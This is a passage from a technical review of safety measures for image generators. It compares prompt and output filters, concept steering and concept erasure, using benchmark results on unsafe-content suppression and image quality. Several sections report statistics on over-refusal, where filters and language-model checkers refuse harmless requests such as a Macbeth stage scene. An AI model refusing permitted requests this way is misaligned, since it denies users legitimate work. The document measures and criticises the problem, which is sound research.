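| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Overall | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The categories differ more than the last column suggests, because most of these prompts produced a harmless picture anyway. Among the prompts that produced a harmful one, 0.6% of those for sexual content and 22% of those for wrongdoing got past the screening. The extremism percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 39 prompts, so the zero in that category means little.

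Neither of these two cards reports how often the service refuses a harmless request.

### Harmless requests that get no picture

A safeguard that blocks whole requests can leave a user with no image for an ordinary prompt, whereas steering or erasure may return a worse image. In the tests in *SafeGuider* (2025), external filters refused some benign prompts, while SLD and ESD returned an image for every one.

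OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives figures for both kinds of error. It compares the prompt and output filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model, which can decline to call the image generator. In each cell below, the first figure is for the filters alone and the second is for the filters plus refusals.

| Test prompts | Violations let through | Acceptable requests refused |
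|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming, all categories | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming, all categories | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |
| Erotic content (human) | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images (human) | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Instructions for illicit activities (automated) | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |

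For violent, abusive or hateful images, the extra layer prevented violations on about 4 more requests in every 100 and refused about 12 more acceptable ones. It refused acceptable requests far less often on prompts meant to reflect real use, presumably because fewer of them lie close to the limits of the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week. At that volume, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly block about 4 million images a week.

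Some false alarms are deliberate. At launch, the 4o service did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children, and OpenAI tuned the classifier that enforced this rule to treat doubtful cases as children. The classifier recognised 97% of the children in a test set, but one in five of the images it labelled "child" belonged in another class. The service could therefore refuse to edit a young-looking adult's own photograph.

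### How false alarms add up

Suppose an operator runs seven checks, one per unsafe concept, and each wrongly blocks 2% of benign prompts. If their errors are independent, a benign prompt passes all seven with probability $0.98^7 = 0.868$, so together the checks wrongly block about 13% of benign prompts. To keep that total at 2%, each check could wrongly block at most 0.29%.

Real checks seldom err independently. The total error rate would be 2% if all seven checks made their mistakes on the same prompts, and 14% if no two erred on the same prompt. Assuming independence therefore gives a total close to the worst case.

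They also concentrate the refusals on fewer people. Suppose a tenth of benign prompts contain something that sounds risky, and each check wrongly blocks 15.5% of these and 0.5% of the rest, which still averages 2% of all benign prompts. If the errors are independent within each group, the seven checks together block about 10% of all benign prompts, but 69% of the risky-sounding ones and only 3% of the others. A nurse preparing a leaflet on wound care or a teacher illustrating a lesson on genocide would often be refused, while most users would hardly notice the filters.

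### OVERT

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of over-refusal, or the rejection of harmless requests, in image generators. It contains 4,600 benign prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories. For example, one benign prompt asks for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger, and its harmful counterpart asks for a photograph of a crime scene with a body.

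The researchers started with WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for language models, and took harmless questions that such models tend to refuse. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn these into image requests for seven categories. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote new prompts because most of the existing ones were too mild or too fanciful to trigger a refusal. Gemini then discarded any prompt it judged harmful, and a program removed near-duplicates. Finally, the researchers gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and kept those it refused often enough. For the harmful set, Gemini rewrote benign prompts from a sample of 1,800.

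Two of the researchers checked 100 prompts per category by hand. In every category, they agreed with at least 92% of Gemini's "benign" labels. They also checked 200 of the harmful prompts and judged 4.5% of them safe.

They then tested Google's Imagen 3, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (both through its API and on the ChatGPT website), FLUX1.1 Pro at its lowest safety tolerance, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an added image checker. They counted an error message, a written refusal or a blacked-out picture as a refusal. The website test used 100 prompts per category, and the others used about 200. Each cell gives the percentage of benign prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful ones.

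| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, website | FLUX1.1 Pro | SD 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individuals) | 36.0 / 58.5 | 7.5 / 55.0 | 88.0 / 93.0 | 14.5 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Privacy (organisations) | 17.5 / 33.3 | 22.0 / 76.8 | 91.0 / 94.0 | 3.0 / 5.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 / 14.5 | 5.5 / 34.5 | 47.0 / 72.0 | 3.0 / 11.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 / 23.2 | 11.0 / 16.0 | 28.0 / 60.0 | 34.5 / 58.8 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
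| Self-harm | 18.0 / 54.0 | 9.0 / 74.2 | 10.0 / 57.0 | 35.0 / 92.4 | 4.0 / 6.1 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 / 100.0 | 34.0 / 98.5 | 36.5 / 100.0 | 62.0 / 99.5 | 7.5 / 16.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 / 58.9 | 42.5 / 48.7 | 74.0 / 67.0 | 72.5 / 58.4 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 / 34.7 | 20.0 / 57.8 | 57.0 / 75.0 | 12.5 / 58.3 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 / 60.0 | 15.0 / 53.5 | 34.0 / 69.0 | 86.5 / 97.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
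| Average | 29.1 / 48.6 | 18.5 / 57.2 | 51.7 / 76.3 | 35.9 / 54.6 | 2.0 / 3.0 |

Cheng and colleagues trace much of the pattern to the type of filter. FLUX1.1 Pro checks the finished image, and this check reacts strongly to violence and nudity but rarely to breaches of privacy. The checker for Stable Diffusion compares images with a fixed list of mostly sexual concepts and rarely refuses anything else. DALL-E 3 adds a text filter based on a language model. They suspect that the website uses the same filters as the API but with a stricter policy. If so, the policy alone nearly tripled over-refusal.

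The filters sometimes seem to respond to a prompt's vocabulary more than its meaning. The DALL-E website and FLUX1.1 Pro both refused more of the benign prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. They rejected a video-game scene of a meeting to plan heroin smuggling but drew a realistic version of the same meeting.

Cheng and colleagues found that systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three vision-language models judged its picture harmless. Ranking the five systems by their overall averages gives a correlation of only 0.7, because the DALL-E API refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and still responded safely to more harmful ones (67.4%, against 57.5% and 62.2%). A better classifier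 can apparently reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter refusals, because the researchers chose prompts that tended to cause them. They included prompts about illegal activities only if Chameleon refused them all eight times, but required just one refusal for sexual content. This stricter requirement probably explains some of the high refusal rates for illegal activities.

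Whether a prompt is benign also depends on policy. OVERT treats crime in a video game as harmless, but a service with many young users might reasonably refuse to draw it. On average, 5% to 11% of the benign prompts led to pictures that the graders judged harmful, so an output filter would have been right to block some of those pictures.

Rewriting the prompts before submission reduced refusals, often because it changed the request. For prompts about illegal activities, the DALL-E website's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, 66% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, and Imagen 3 still refused half of them.

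### Newer models

Over-refusal persists, but its rate differs greatly between providers. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) requested scenes such as a person sprinting on a track, without specifying attributes such as race or religion. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of 5,493 requests, mostly in the groups concerned with race, religion and profession, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The prompts come from recorded stereotypes, so some may touch on sensitive subjects, and the counts include images missing for any reason. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of tools for interactive storytelling, GPT Image 2 wrongly refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

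Language models now do much of the prompt checking, and they show the same link between caution and over-refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between their safety on harmful prompts and their refusal of benign ones. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the benign questions. Models wrongly refused questions close to hate and discrimination most often, at 16.3% on average, compared with 3.3% for illegal activities.

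When a published false-alarm rate is very low, the test set needs a close look. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an evaluation with a rate of 0.0–0.4% on clean images. The guard under test had already passed every image as safe, and the researchers had regenerated any prompt that set off a false alarm. *FVH-Bench* (2026) has a more demanding control set of 200 harmless images, such as guides, notices and interfaces, in the same visual forms as its harmful examples.

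### Where screening falls short

Like steering, screening protects a model only while the provider controls access to it. Screening can also only allow or block an image, whereas steering might return the requested scene with the figure clothed. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *API Issue*, describes a request for six pictures that returned only an error naming the output check and the category "sexual". OpenAI has tried to make refusals rarer. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, its head of model behaviour describes a shift in 2025 from "blanket refusals" in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on real-world harm.

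Newer systems change risky requests as well as blocking them, which blurs the distinction between screening and altering generation. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 reasons about a prompt before drawing and can turn a forbidden request into a safe one. On the same adversarial prompts, 6.7% of its pictures were violations before blocking, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The checks caught 87.5% of the violations in thinking mode and 96.1% in standard mode, so the final share of safe outcomes was almost the same, at 99.2% and 99.1%. *SafeGuider* also has a second step that repairs false alarms, and it returned an image for every benign prompt in its tests. In other designs, a language model reads the prompt and chooses which target to steer away from.

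A system that both blocks requests and alters images can do either to a harmless request. A refusal rate would miss the altered images, so *InGuard* (2026) measures "benign disturbance", the share of safe requests that the system either blocks or answers with an image that no longer fully matches the prompt when the original image did.

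## Do several targets weaken one another's suppression?

Screening can use a separate classifier for each harm, so adding one doesn't make the others miss more. With steering and erasure, adding a target may weaken suppression of the others, because all the targets have to share one correction or one set of weights. Xiang and colleagues describe the usual practice of joining all the unsafe keywords into a single text, on the assumption that the harms are compatible. In their tests on sexual prompts, the full list let through far more nudity than a text about sexual content alone.

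### Perpendicular directions can still dilute one another

The argument for suppressing a long list of targets relies partly on the fact that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so the typical cosine is 0.036, and the angle is about two degrees from a right angle.

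Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, apply similar reasoning to erasure. Like UCE, their method calculates new key and value matrices, but it confines the edit to directions that ordinary captions hardly use. They expect edits for unrelated targets to stay largely independent because those targets overlap so little, though they warn that related targets may interact. When they removed nudity and violence together, NudeNet's count of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 560 to 116. A two-target edit can therefore work, but without a matching figure for nudity alone, we can't tell whether adding violence weakened the suppression of nudity.

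Low overlap protects the targets only if each one receives its own full correction. Suppose $u_1, \dots, u_7$ are seven safety directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and a safeguard steers along their average:

$$m = \frac{1}{7}\,(u_1 + \dots + u_7), \qquad m \cdot u_i = \frac{1}{7}$$

Averaging the seven directions gives each target one-seventh of the correction it would get alone, even though no direction opposes any other. Rescaling the average to length 1 raises that share only to $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 38%.

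If every pair of directions has cosine $\rho$ instead of zero, each target keeps $(1 + 6\rho)/7$ of its correction. That is 57% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 6% at $\rho = -0.1$, and at $\rho = -1/6$ the directions cancel completely. So the overlap that Wei and colleagues worry about in erasure would help a safeguard that averages.

SLD makes one prediction for the whole text of keywords rather than averaging a separate direction for each, and that prediction may favour some keywords over others. How much suppression each target loses has to be measured.

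### One set of prompts, several directions

Xiang and colleagues took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a set written to test video generators. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SLD, changing only the unsafe text. They used NudeNet to classify the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 to classify those from the violent prompts. They then repeated the test with SAFREE, which filters the prompt's embeddings, and with Stable Diffusion 3 as the image model. The table gives harmful rates.

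| Categories in the unsafe text | Sexual prompts: SLD | Sexual: SAFREE | Sexual: SD 3 | Violent prompts: SLD | Violent: SAFREE | Violent: SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2% | 67.2% | 51.0% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 49.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 32.6% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 68.8% | 40.4% | 6.2% | 22.0% | 22.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 72.6% | 50.2% | 34.6% | 41.0% | 30.4% |
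| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 67.6% | 43.8% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 41.0% | 13.2% | 20.4% | 31.0% | 30.2% |
| All seven | 48.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% | 13.6% | 26.6% | 24.0% |

With SLD, 16 of the 500 sexual prompts produced a harmful image when only the sexual keywords were used, compared with 244 when the keywords for all seven categories were used. The gap is too large to be chance, and suppression also weakens with SAFREE and on Stable Diffusion 3.

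The size of this weakening varies widely. On sexual prompts, the full list kept 29% of the reduction that the sexual keywords alone achieved in SLD, 12% in SAFREE and 76% on Stable Diffusion 3. On violent prompts, it kept between 84% and 96% of what the violence keywords alone achieved. Part of this difference is probably because nine of the 20 keywords in SLD's standard text concern violence and only two concern sexual content. Violence may therefore dominate the combined direction.

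The wording of the keywords also affects the harmful rate. Xiang and colleagues tried a coarse list of the seven category names and a detailed list of 42 keywords. With the coarse list, the harmful rate on sexual prompts rose from 12.2% under the sexual keyword alone to 42.9% under all seven. With the detailed list, it rose from 2.8% to 25.8%. They conclude that the problem doesn't depend on the choice of keywords. It did occur with both lists, but the harmful rates were lower with the detailed one.

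The results for the detailed list, however, don't fit the idea that each added target weakens suppression. Targeting hate and sexual content together gave 28.2%, slightly worse than targeting all seven categories. Part of the list may not have reached the network, because its 42 keywords and the 41 commas between them need at least 83 tokens and the encoder has room for 77. The results may also contain a copying error, since each of the two combined texts has the same result on violent prompts under the standard and detailed lists (20.4% for one text and 13.6% for the other).

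### Dilution or opposition?

Xiang and colleagues go further than dilution, arguing that safety directions for different harms can oppose one another, so that steering away from one harm pushes the image towards another. They call this a "harmful conflict". Their main example is the hate direction, which raised the harmful rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 72.4%.

If we treat the two sets of 500 images as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points. That rise of 5.2 points is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Both conditions used the same prompts, so a paired comparison might be more sensitive, but it would need the results for each prompt.

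The replications are weaker evidence than they seem because they share a baseline. SAFREE with the hate keywords gave 72.6% and the coarse list gave 72.7%, but both are compared with the same unguarded rate of 67.2%. If those unguarded images happened to contain slightly less nudity than usual, all three rises would be too large. The rate was 67.4% with the detailed hate keywords, and on Stable Diffusion 3 it fell from 51.0% to 50.2%.

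Violent prompts show no sign of amplification. Every mismatched direction lowered their harmful rate, and the illegal-activity keywords lowered it from 52.8% to 18.6% with SLD, possibly because violence shares visual content with hate and crime, so steering away from those also removes some of the violence. The detectors may also contribute, since Q16 reacts to offensive content in general and NudeNet responds only to exposed body parts. Almost any change that makes a picture milder can therefore lower the Q16 score.

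To show that the directions for different harms conflict, Xiang and colleagues reduced them to three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. In the resulting plots, the arrows diverge and some point opposite ways. But standard PCA first subtracts the average vector, so the remaining vectors sum to zero and some of the arrows must point against others, even if all the original directions were similar.

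They also defined a retention ratio, which measures how much of each category's direction survives in the combined one. With $g$ as the combined direction and $g_k$ as the direction for category $k$, it is

$$\text{retention}_k = \frac{g \cdot g_k}{\|g\|\,\|g_k\|}$$

The ratio is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Xiang and colleagues computed it at every sampling step and found that it fluctuated, and that it was especially low for sexual content on sexual prompts. This agrees with the harmful rates and is good evidence that the combined direction represents nudity poorly. But in the example with seven perpendicular directions, each has a retention ratio of 0.38 even though none of them oppose each other, so a low positive ratio is consistent with dilution alone. Only a negative ratio would indicate that the combined direction pushes the image towards a target.

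There is strong evidence for dilution, at least for sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only weak evidence that suppressing one harm increases another.

### Letting the best-aligned target steer

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), keeps a separate direction for each category and chooses one at every step instead of combining them. The SLD version picks the category whose direction has the largest cosine with the prompt's direction, the same measure as EBSG's alignment score, and SLD steers away from that category alone. The SAFREE version projects the prompt's embedding away from each category's unsafe subspace and picks the category that leaves the shortest remainder. A category with more keywords has a larger subspace, so it tends to be picked more often, whether or not it fits the prompt better.

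Xiang and colleagues compared this with having a language model choose the category from the prompt before generation starts. They tried GPT-4o and QwenGuard, a model built for safety classification. In the table below, Unsafe Diffusion is a set of 904 user-written prompts, and CoProv2 is a set of prompts written by language models. An image counts as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it.

| Safeguard | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProv2 |
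|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% |
| SLD, one text for all categories | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% |
| SLD, GPT-4o chooses | 11.6% | 12.3% | 20.1% | – |
| SLD, QwenGuard chooses | 14.0% | 21.1% | 23.3% | – |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| SAFREE, all categories | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% |

CASG improved both safeguards on every set and barely changed scores on ordinary prompts. The gain on I2P varied by category. Xiang and colleagues report in their supplement that, with SLD, the harmful rate had a relative drop of 61% for sexual content, 27% for illegal activity, 14% for violence and 1% for harassment. The large gain for sexual content fits the idea that the standard text gives nudity too small a share.

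Some of CASG's advantage may come from making up for poorly chosen keywords. When Xiang and colleagues replaced SLD's keywords with synonyms, the harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8% without CASG. That drop is about two-thirds as large as the one CASG produced with the original keywords. Adding CASG to the synonyms lowered the rate by another 4.2 points, to 10.6%.

The comparison with GPT-4o was close on I2P and T2VSafetyBench but not on Unsafe Diffusion, where GPT-4o did worse than the combined text. Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models misclassify ambiguous prompts and that a choice made at the start can't adapt to changes during generation. The results support the first explanation, because both language models chose once, before generation, yet their results on T2VSafetyBench differ by almost nine points, so the quality of the choice must matter. Unsafe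 Diffusion also includes political images, which match none of the seven categories, so some of its prompts have no correct choice. To find out how much the repeated choice contributes, one could freeze CASG's selection after the first few steps and measure how far the harmful rate rises.

Repeating the choice also slows SLD, which then needs a separate prediction for every category. On an H100 chip, SLD took 4.0 seconds per image with the combined text and 10.3 seconds with CASG and seven categories, roughly one extra second per category. SAFREE's time rose only from 3.9 to 3.98 seconds.

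### When one prompt contains two harms

CASG steers away from only one category at a time. Suppose the direction of a prompt for a naked, bleeding figure has a cosine of 0.50 with sexual content and 0.45 with violence. CASG steers away from sexual content and applies no separate correction for violence.

The violence may still decrease, because the sexual keywords alone cut the harmful rate on violent prompts from 52.8% to 26.4%. If violence has the higher cosine, most of the nudity would probably remain, because the violence keywords lowered the harmful rate on sexual prompts only from 67.2% to 59.4%.

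With SLD, the chosen category can change during generation. Once the correction has reduced the cosine for sexual content below 0.45, violence becomes the chosen category. Xiang and colleagues show that on a sexual prompt, the cosines for all the categories fell more under CASG than under ordinary SLD. But if the cosines fall together, the category with the highest one may stay highest until the end. A late switch might also come after the early steps have fixed the pose and the position of a wound.

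When CASG is used with SAFREE, it can't switch categories during generation, because it chooses the category from the prompt's embedding, which stays the same throughout. It therefore never targets a second category. On a prompt with two harms, this version could do worse than ordinary SAFREE, which removes the components of both. Some I2P prompts belong to more than one category, but Xiang and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

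EBSG, Kil and colleagues' method, can steer away from several targets in the same step because it divides the image among them. It can steer a torso away from nudity and a hand away from a weapon, so the targets conflict only where they overlap in the image.

### From one target to seven

Kil and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence against a general rule that longer target lists weaken suppression. They ran every safeguard twice, once with only the matching target and once with all seven, using the same 60 prompts per I2P category and the same grading as in their other tests. The table shows the safety rate with one target and then with seven.

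| Category | SLD Max | SAFREE | EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 86.7% → 78.3% | 83.3% → 85.0% | 98.3% → 88.3% |
| Violence | 68.3% → 61.7% | 73.3% → 48.3% | 88.3% → 85.0% |
| Self-harm | 5.0% → 23.3% | 36.7% → 36.7% | 58.3% → 66.7% |
| Shocking images | 26.7% → 43.3% | 81.7% → 25.0% | 93.3% → 88.3% |
| Illegal activity | 41.7% → 40.0% | 35.0% → 40.0% | 46.7% → 65.0% |
| Harassment | 18.3% → 36.7% | 28.3% → 33.3% | 63.3% → 60.0% |
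| Hate | 30.0% → 26.7% | 43.3% → 25.0% | 66.7% → 58.3% |
| Average | 39.5% → 44.3% | 54.5% → 41.9% | 73.6% → 73.1% |

SAFREE lost 12.6 points on average, SLD at its Max setting gained 4.8, and EBSG stayed level. With 420 images in each condition, SAFREE's loss is too large to be chance, but SLD's gain could be. Single categories are much noisier because each has only 60 prompts. A change of up to about 18 points in one category could be chance if the two sets of images are independent. SAFREE's losses on violence and shocking images are well beyond that, but most of the other changes are not.

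EBSG's average holds steady, but it loses 10 points on sexual content and gains 18 on illegal activity. Kil and colleagues suggest that overlap can help because neighbouring targets can catch what a single target misses, for example when a violent scene also contains self-harm. However, the 18-point gain is only just large enough to take seriously.

The safety rate can fall either because an image is harmful or because it no longer matches the prompt. Averaging the grades over the seven categories separates these two causes. UCE and RECE, which calculate new weights from a formula, serve as comparisons.

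| Safeguard | Safety rate, 1 → 7 targets | Fully harmful, 1 → 7 | Off-topic, 1 → 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Max | 39.5% → 44.3% | 22.4% → 21.9% | 38.1% → 33.8% |
| SAFREE | 54.5% → 41.9% | 41.9% → 28.1% | 3.6% → 30.0% |
| EBSG | 73.6% → 73.1% | 12.1% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 19.1% |
| UCE | 33.8% → 35.2% | 49.3% → 37.6% | 16.9% → 27.2% |
| RECE | 37.6% → 29.1% | 30.0% → 15.5% | 32.4% → 55.5% |

With the longer list, four of the five safeguards produced clearly fewer fully harmful images on average, and the fifth produced no more. SAFREE's safety rate fell because 30% of its images went off-topic. In the clearest case, harassment, SAFREE left 70.0% of the images fully harmful when that was its only target, compared with 73.3% for the unguarded model. With seven targets, 13.3% were fully harmful and 53.3% were off-topic.

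Violence and shocking images are the exceptions. With seven targets, SAFREE's share of fully harmful images rose from 25.0% to 43.3% for violence and from 16.7% to 68.3% for shocking images. SAFREE flags only words that stand out from the rest of the prompt. With phrases for seven targets, every word lies closer to some phrase, so a violent word may stand out less. That could explain both increases, although nobody has tested it.

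### The second target does most of the damage

If the number of targets caused the loss, suppression should decline steadily as the list grows. Kil and colleagues also tested lists of two targets (sexual content and violence) and three (those two plus shocking images). The averages for the three lists cover different categories, so a single category gives a better comparison. These are the safety rates on violent prompts.

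| Safeguard | Violence alone | 2 targets | 3 targets | 7 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Max | 68.3% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 61.7% |
| SAFREE | 73.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| EBSG | 88.3% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |

SAFREE lost 30 points when sexual content was added to the list, then fell no further. EBSG lost 25 points at the same stage but recovered almost all of them as the list grew. Only SLD kept declining from one target to three, and it too improved with seven. On sexual prompts, SAFREE stayed between 83% and 87% throughout, while EBSG fell from 98.3% to 90.0% with the second target and then changed little.

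This pattern doesn't fit a model in which every target takes an equal share of the suppression. The later additions include self-harm, harassment and illegal activity, which have more in common with violence than sexual content does, so adding them may have strengthened the suppression of violence. Some of the drop at two targets may also come from a change of settings, since Kil and colleagues used SAFREE's official multi-concept configuration in the longer runs.

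### Joint erasure in the weights

Erasure can avoid averaging directions, but each target still gets only part of the training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. Their method, CeFlune, compares how the network's linear modules respond to a target's name and to an empty prompt. It then retrains only the modules whose two responses change differently during generation.

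They removed five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes. When each target was removed from its own copy of the model, the average erasure rate, which is the share of images in which a detector no longer found the target, was 96.2%. Removing all five from one copy lowered the average to 83.9%. The erasure rate for nudity fell from 94.0% to 65.0% and the rate for churches from 88.0% to 67.0%, while the other three stayed at 89.5% or above.

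Resemblance between targets can't easily explain these drops, since nudity and churches have little in common with each other or with garbage trucks. The two targets with the largest drops also had the lowest rates when erased alone, so the harder targets may have needed more training. At each training step, Li and colleagues averaged the erasure losses of the five targets, so each had a fifth of the weight. If a run five times as long as their standard 600 updates restored the single-target rates, the cause would be too little training rather than incompatible targets.

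One result from Xiang and colleagues suggests that combining concepts into a single text can also make erasure ineffective. When they retrained a model with ESD to erase SLD's 20 keywords as a single text, the harmful rate on I2P fell only from 42.2% to 42.0%. ESD suppresses nudity far better when nudity is its only target. The keyword text may have given ESD a direction too vague to learn from, though a poorly configured run would give a similar result.

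### What would reconcile the results

The studies disagree most about SLD on sexual prompts. When SLD's text included all seven categories, Xiang and colleagues still found exposed nudity in 48.8% of the images, while Kil and colleagues graded only 3.3% as fully harmful. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this gap. Without a safeguard, Xiang and colleagues' prompts led to harmful images 67.2% of the time, compared with 28.3% for Kil and colleagues' prompts. The graders also differed.

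A weak correction may be enough for a mild prompt. Suppose the correction for nudity has strength 1 when the sexual keywords are used alone, and 0.14 when the combined text is used. A prompt that needs 0.1 is safe either way, but a prompt that needs 0.5 is safe only when the sexual keywords are used alone. A test that uses only mild prompts could therefore fail to detect severe dilution.

Weaker suppression could even improve the score where the full correction was too strong. On self-harm prompts, going from one target to seven cut SLD Max's share of off-topic images from 87% to 70% and raised its safety rate from 5.0% to 23.3%. The harmful rate that Xiang and colleagues use would barely show such a gain, because it counts off-topic images as safe.

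A controlled test could distinguish dilution from opposition. It would start with a text about sexual content and compare the effect of adding six harmless phrases, such as names of furniture, with that of adding the six other unsafe categories. If both additions let through the same amount of nudity, the cause is dilution, and a stronger correction should restore the lost suppression. In SLD, that would mean lifting the cap on the correction's size. If only the unsafe categories let more nudity through, their directions probably oppose the one for nudity, and turning up the combined text would also strengthen the opposing part. The test would need both mild and explicit prompts, some with two harms, and a grader that reports harmful and off-topic images separately.

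## How much ordinary generation suffers as the list grows

Each concept added to a safeguard's list may also degrade images from benign prompts, so the safeguard can become less useful even if it still suppresses every target. In the available tests, this damage ranges from almost none to the loss of any recognisable picture.

### A second target

Choi and colleagues measured the effect of going from one target concept to two with Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), their gated steering method. They generated images from 1,000 COCO captions and computed FID against the unguarded model's images.

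| Targets | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.10 |
| Nudity | 36.05 | 30.85 |
| Violence | 37.63 | 30.84 |
| Both | 43.15 | 30.66 |

Adding the second target raised FID by 5.5 to 7.1 points, depending on which target came first. Suppression of nudity also weakened slightly on all three adversarial sets. On P4D, for example, the harmful rate rose from 2.6% to 4.6%.

Some of the extra damage probably comes from false alarms, since a benign prompt can now open either of two gates. Choi and colleagues don't report how often each gate opens on COCO captions, so the higher FID could also come from larger changes to the same images.

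CRG disturbed benign images less with two targets than ordinary negative guidance, which has no gate, did with one. Ordinary negative guidance had an FID of 51.74 with nudity as its only target and 50.76 with violence. Making CRG stricter about nudity alone, by lowering its threshold from 30 to 15, raised FID to 42.48, almost as much as adding violence did.

### From one category to seven, and to ten objects

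The methods' results differ more on longer lists. Zheng and colleagues edited Z-Image to erase several lists of concepts, using both OPSD-Erase and their ESD-style approximation. They tested the edited models on GenEval and left out prompts that mentioned an erased concept, so the intended erasure alone doesn't explain a lower score.

| Targets | ESD-style, GenEval | ESD-style, CLIP score | OPSD-Erase, GenEval | OPSD-Erase, CLIP score |
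|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.21 | 28.51 | 61.21 | 28.51 |
| Cats | 55.49 | 27.94 | 57.48 | 28.66 |
| Sexual content | 54.05 | 27.59 | 59.05 | 27.53 |
| Seven I2P categories | 14.48 | 20.74 | 55.23 | 27.81 |
| Ten objects, jointly | 15.24 | 23.44 | 60.07 | 28.51 |
| Ten objects, one after another | – | – | 61.58 | 28.50 |

With one target, the ESD-style edit looks like a reasonable choice, lowering the GenEval score by about six or seven points. With seven unsafe categories, the edited model collapses. Its harmful rate is still lower than OPSD-Erase's (1.3% versus 4.1%), so an operator who looked only at that number would pick the broken model. The collapse barely shows even in some benign scores. DPG, another test of how well images follow prompts, fell only from 86.31 to 81.21.

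The ten-object test suggests that much of that low harmful rate came from the collapse. Zheng and colleagues chose common objects, including bananas, candles and umbrellas, and gave each a harmless substitute. They expected these objects to be easier for an automatic grader to recognise than unsafe concepts, and harder to erase because they appear more often in training data. Although the ESD-style model had lost most of its ability to follow prompts, it still drew the erased object in about 20% of images on average, and in 50% for umbrellas.

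According to the grader, OPSD-Erase removed all ten objects completely, whether it erased them jointly or sequentially. In the sequential test, Zheng and colleagues updated the same model repeatedly, erasing one more object each time. After the tenth update, the earlier objects were still absent, and the model's GenEval score was slightly higher than before any erasure.

Erasing ten objects can't really harm ordinary generation less than erasing one, so the scores must vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the length of the list. The drop to 55.23 for the seven unsafe categories may therefore not be meaningfully larger than the drop to 57.48 for cats alone. With OPSD-Erase, ordinary generation doesn't clearly get worse as the list grows to ten targets. The group that developed OPSD-Erase produced all these figures, and the ESD-style comparison may not be the best possible version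 of ESD for Z-Image.

### What seven categories cost under different safeguards

Xiang and colleagues ran a wider comparison at a fixed list length. They gave SLD's 20 keywords to every safeguard except SafetyDPO, a fine-tuned model that they used as released. The table orders the safeguards by how much they changed images generated from 1,000 COCO captions.

| Safeguard | Harmful rate, I2P | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
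|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 42.2% | – | 31.43 |
| ESD | 42.0% | 38.15 | 31.35 |
| SAFREE | 20.0% | 43.78 | 30.53 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 46.25 | 30.35 |
| SafetyDPO | 13.7% | 49.64 | 30.61 |
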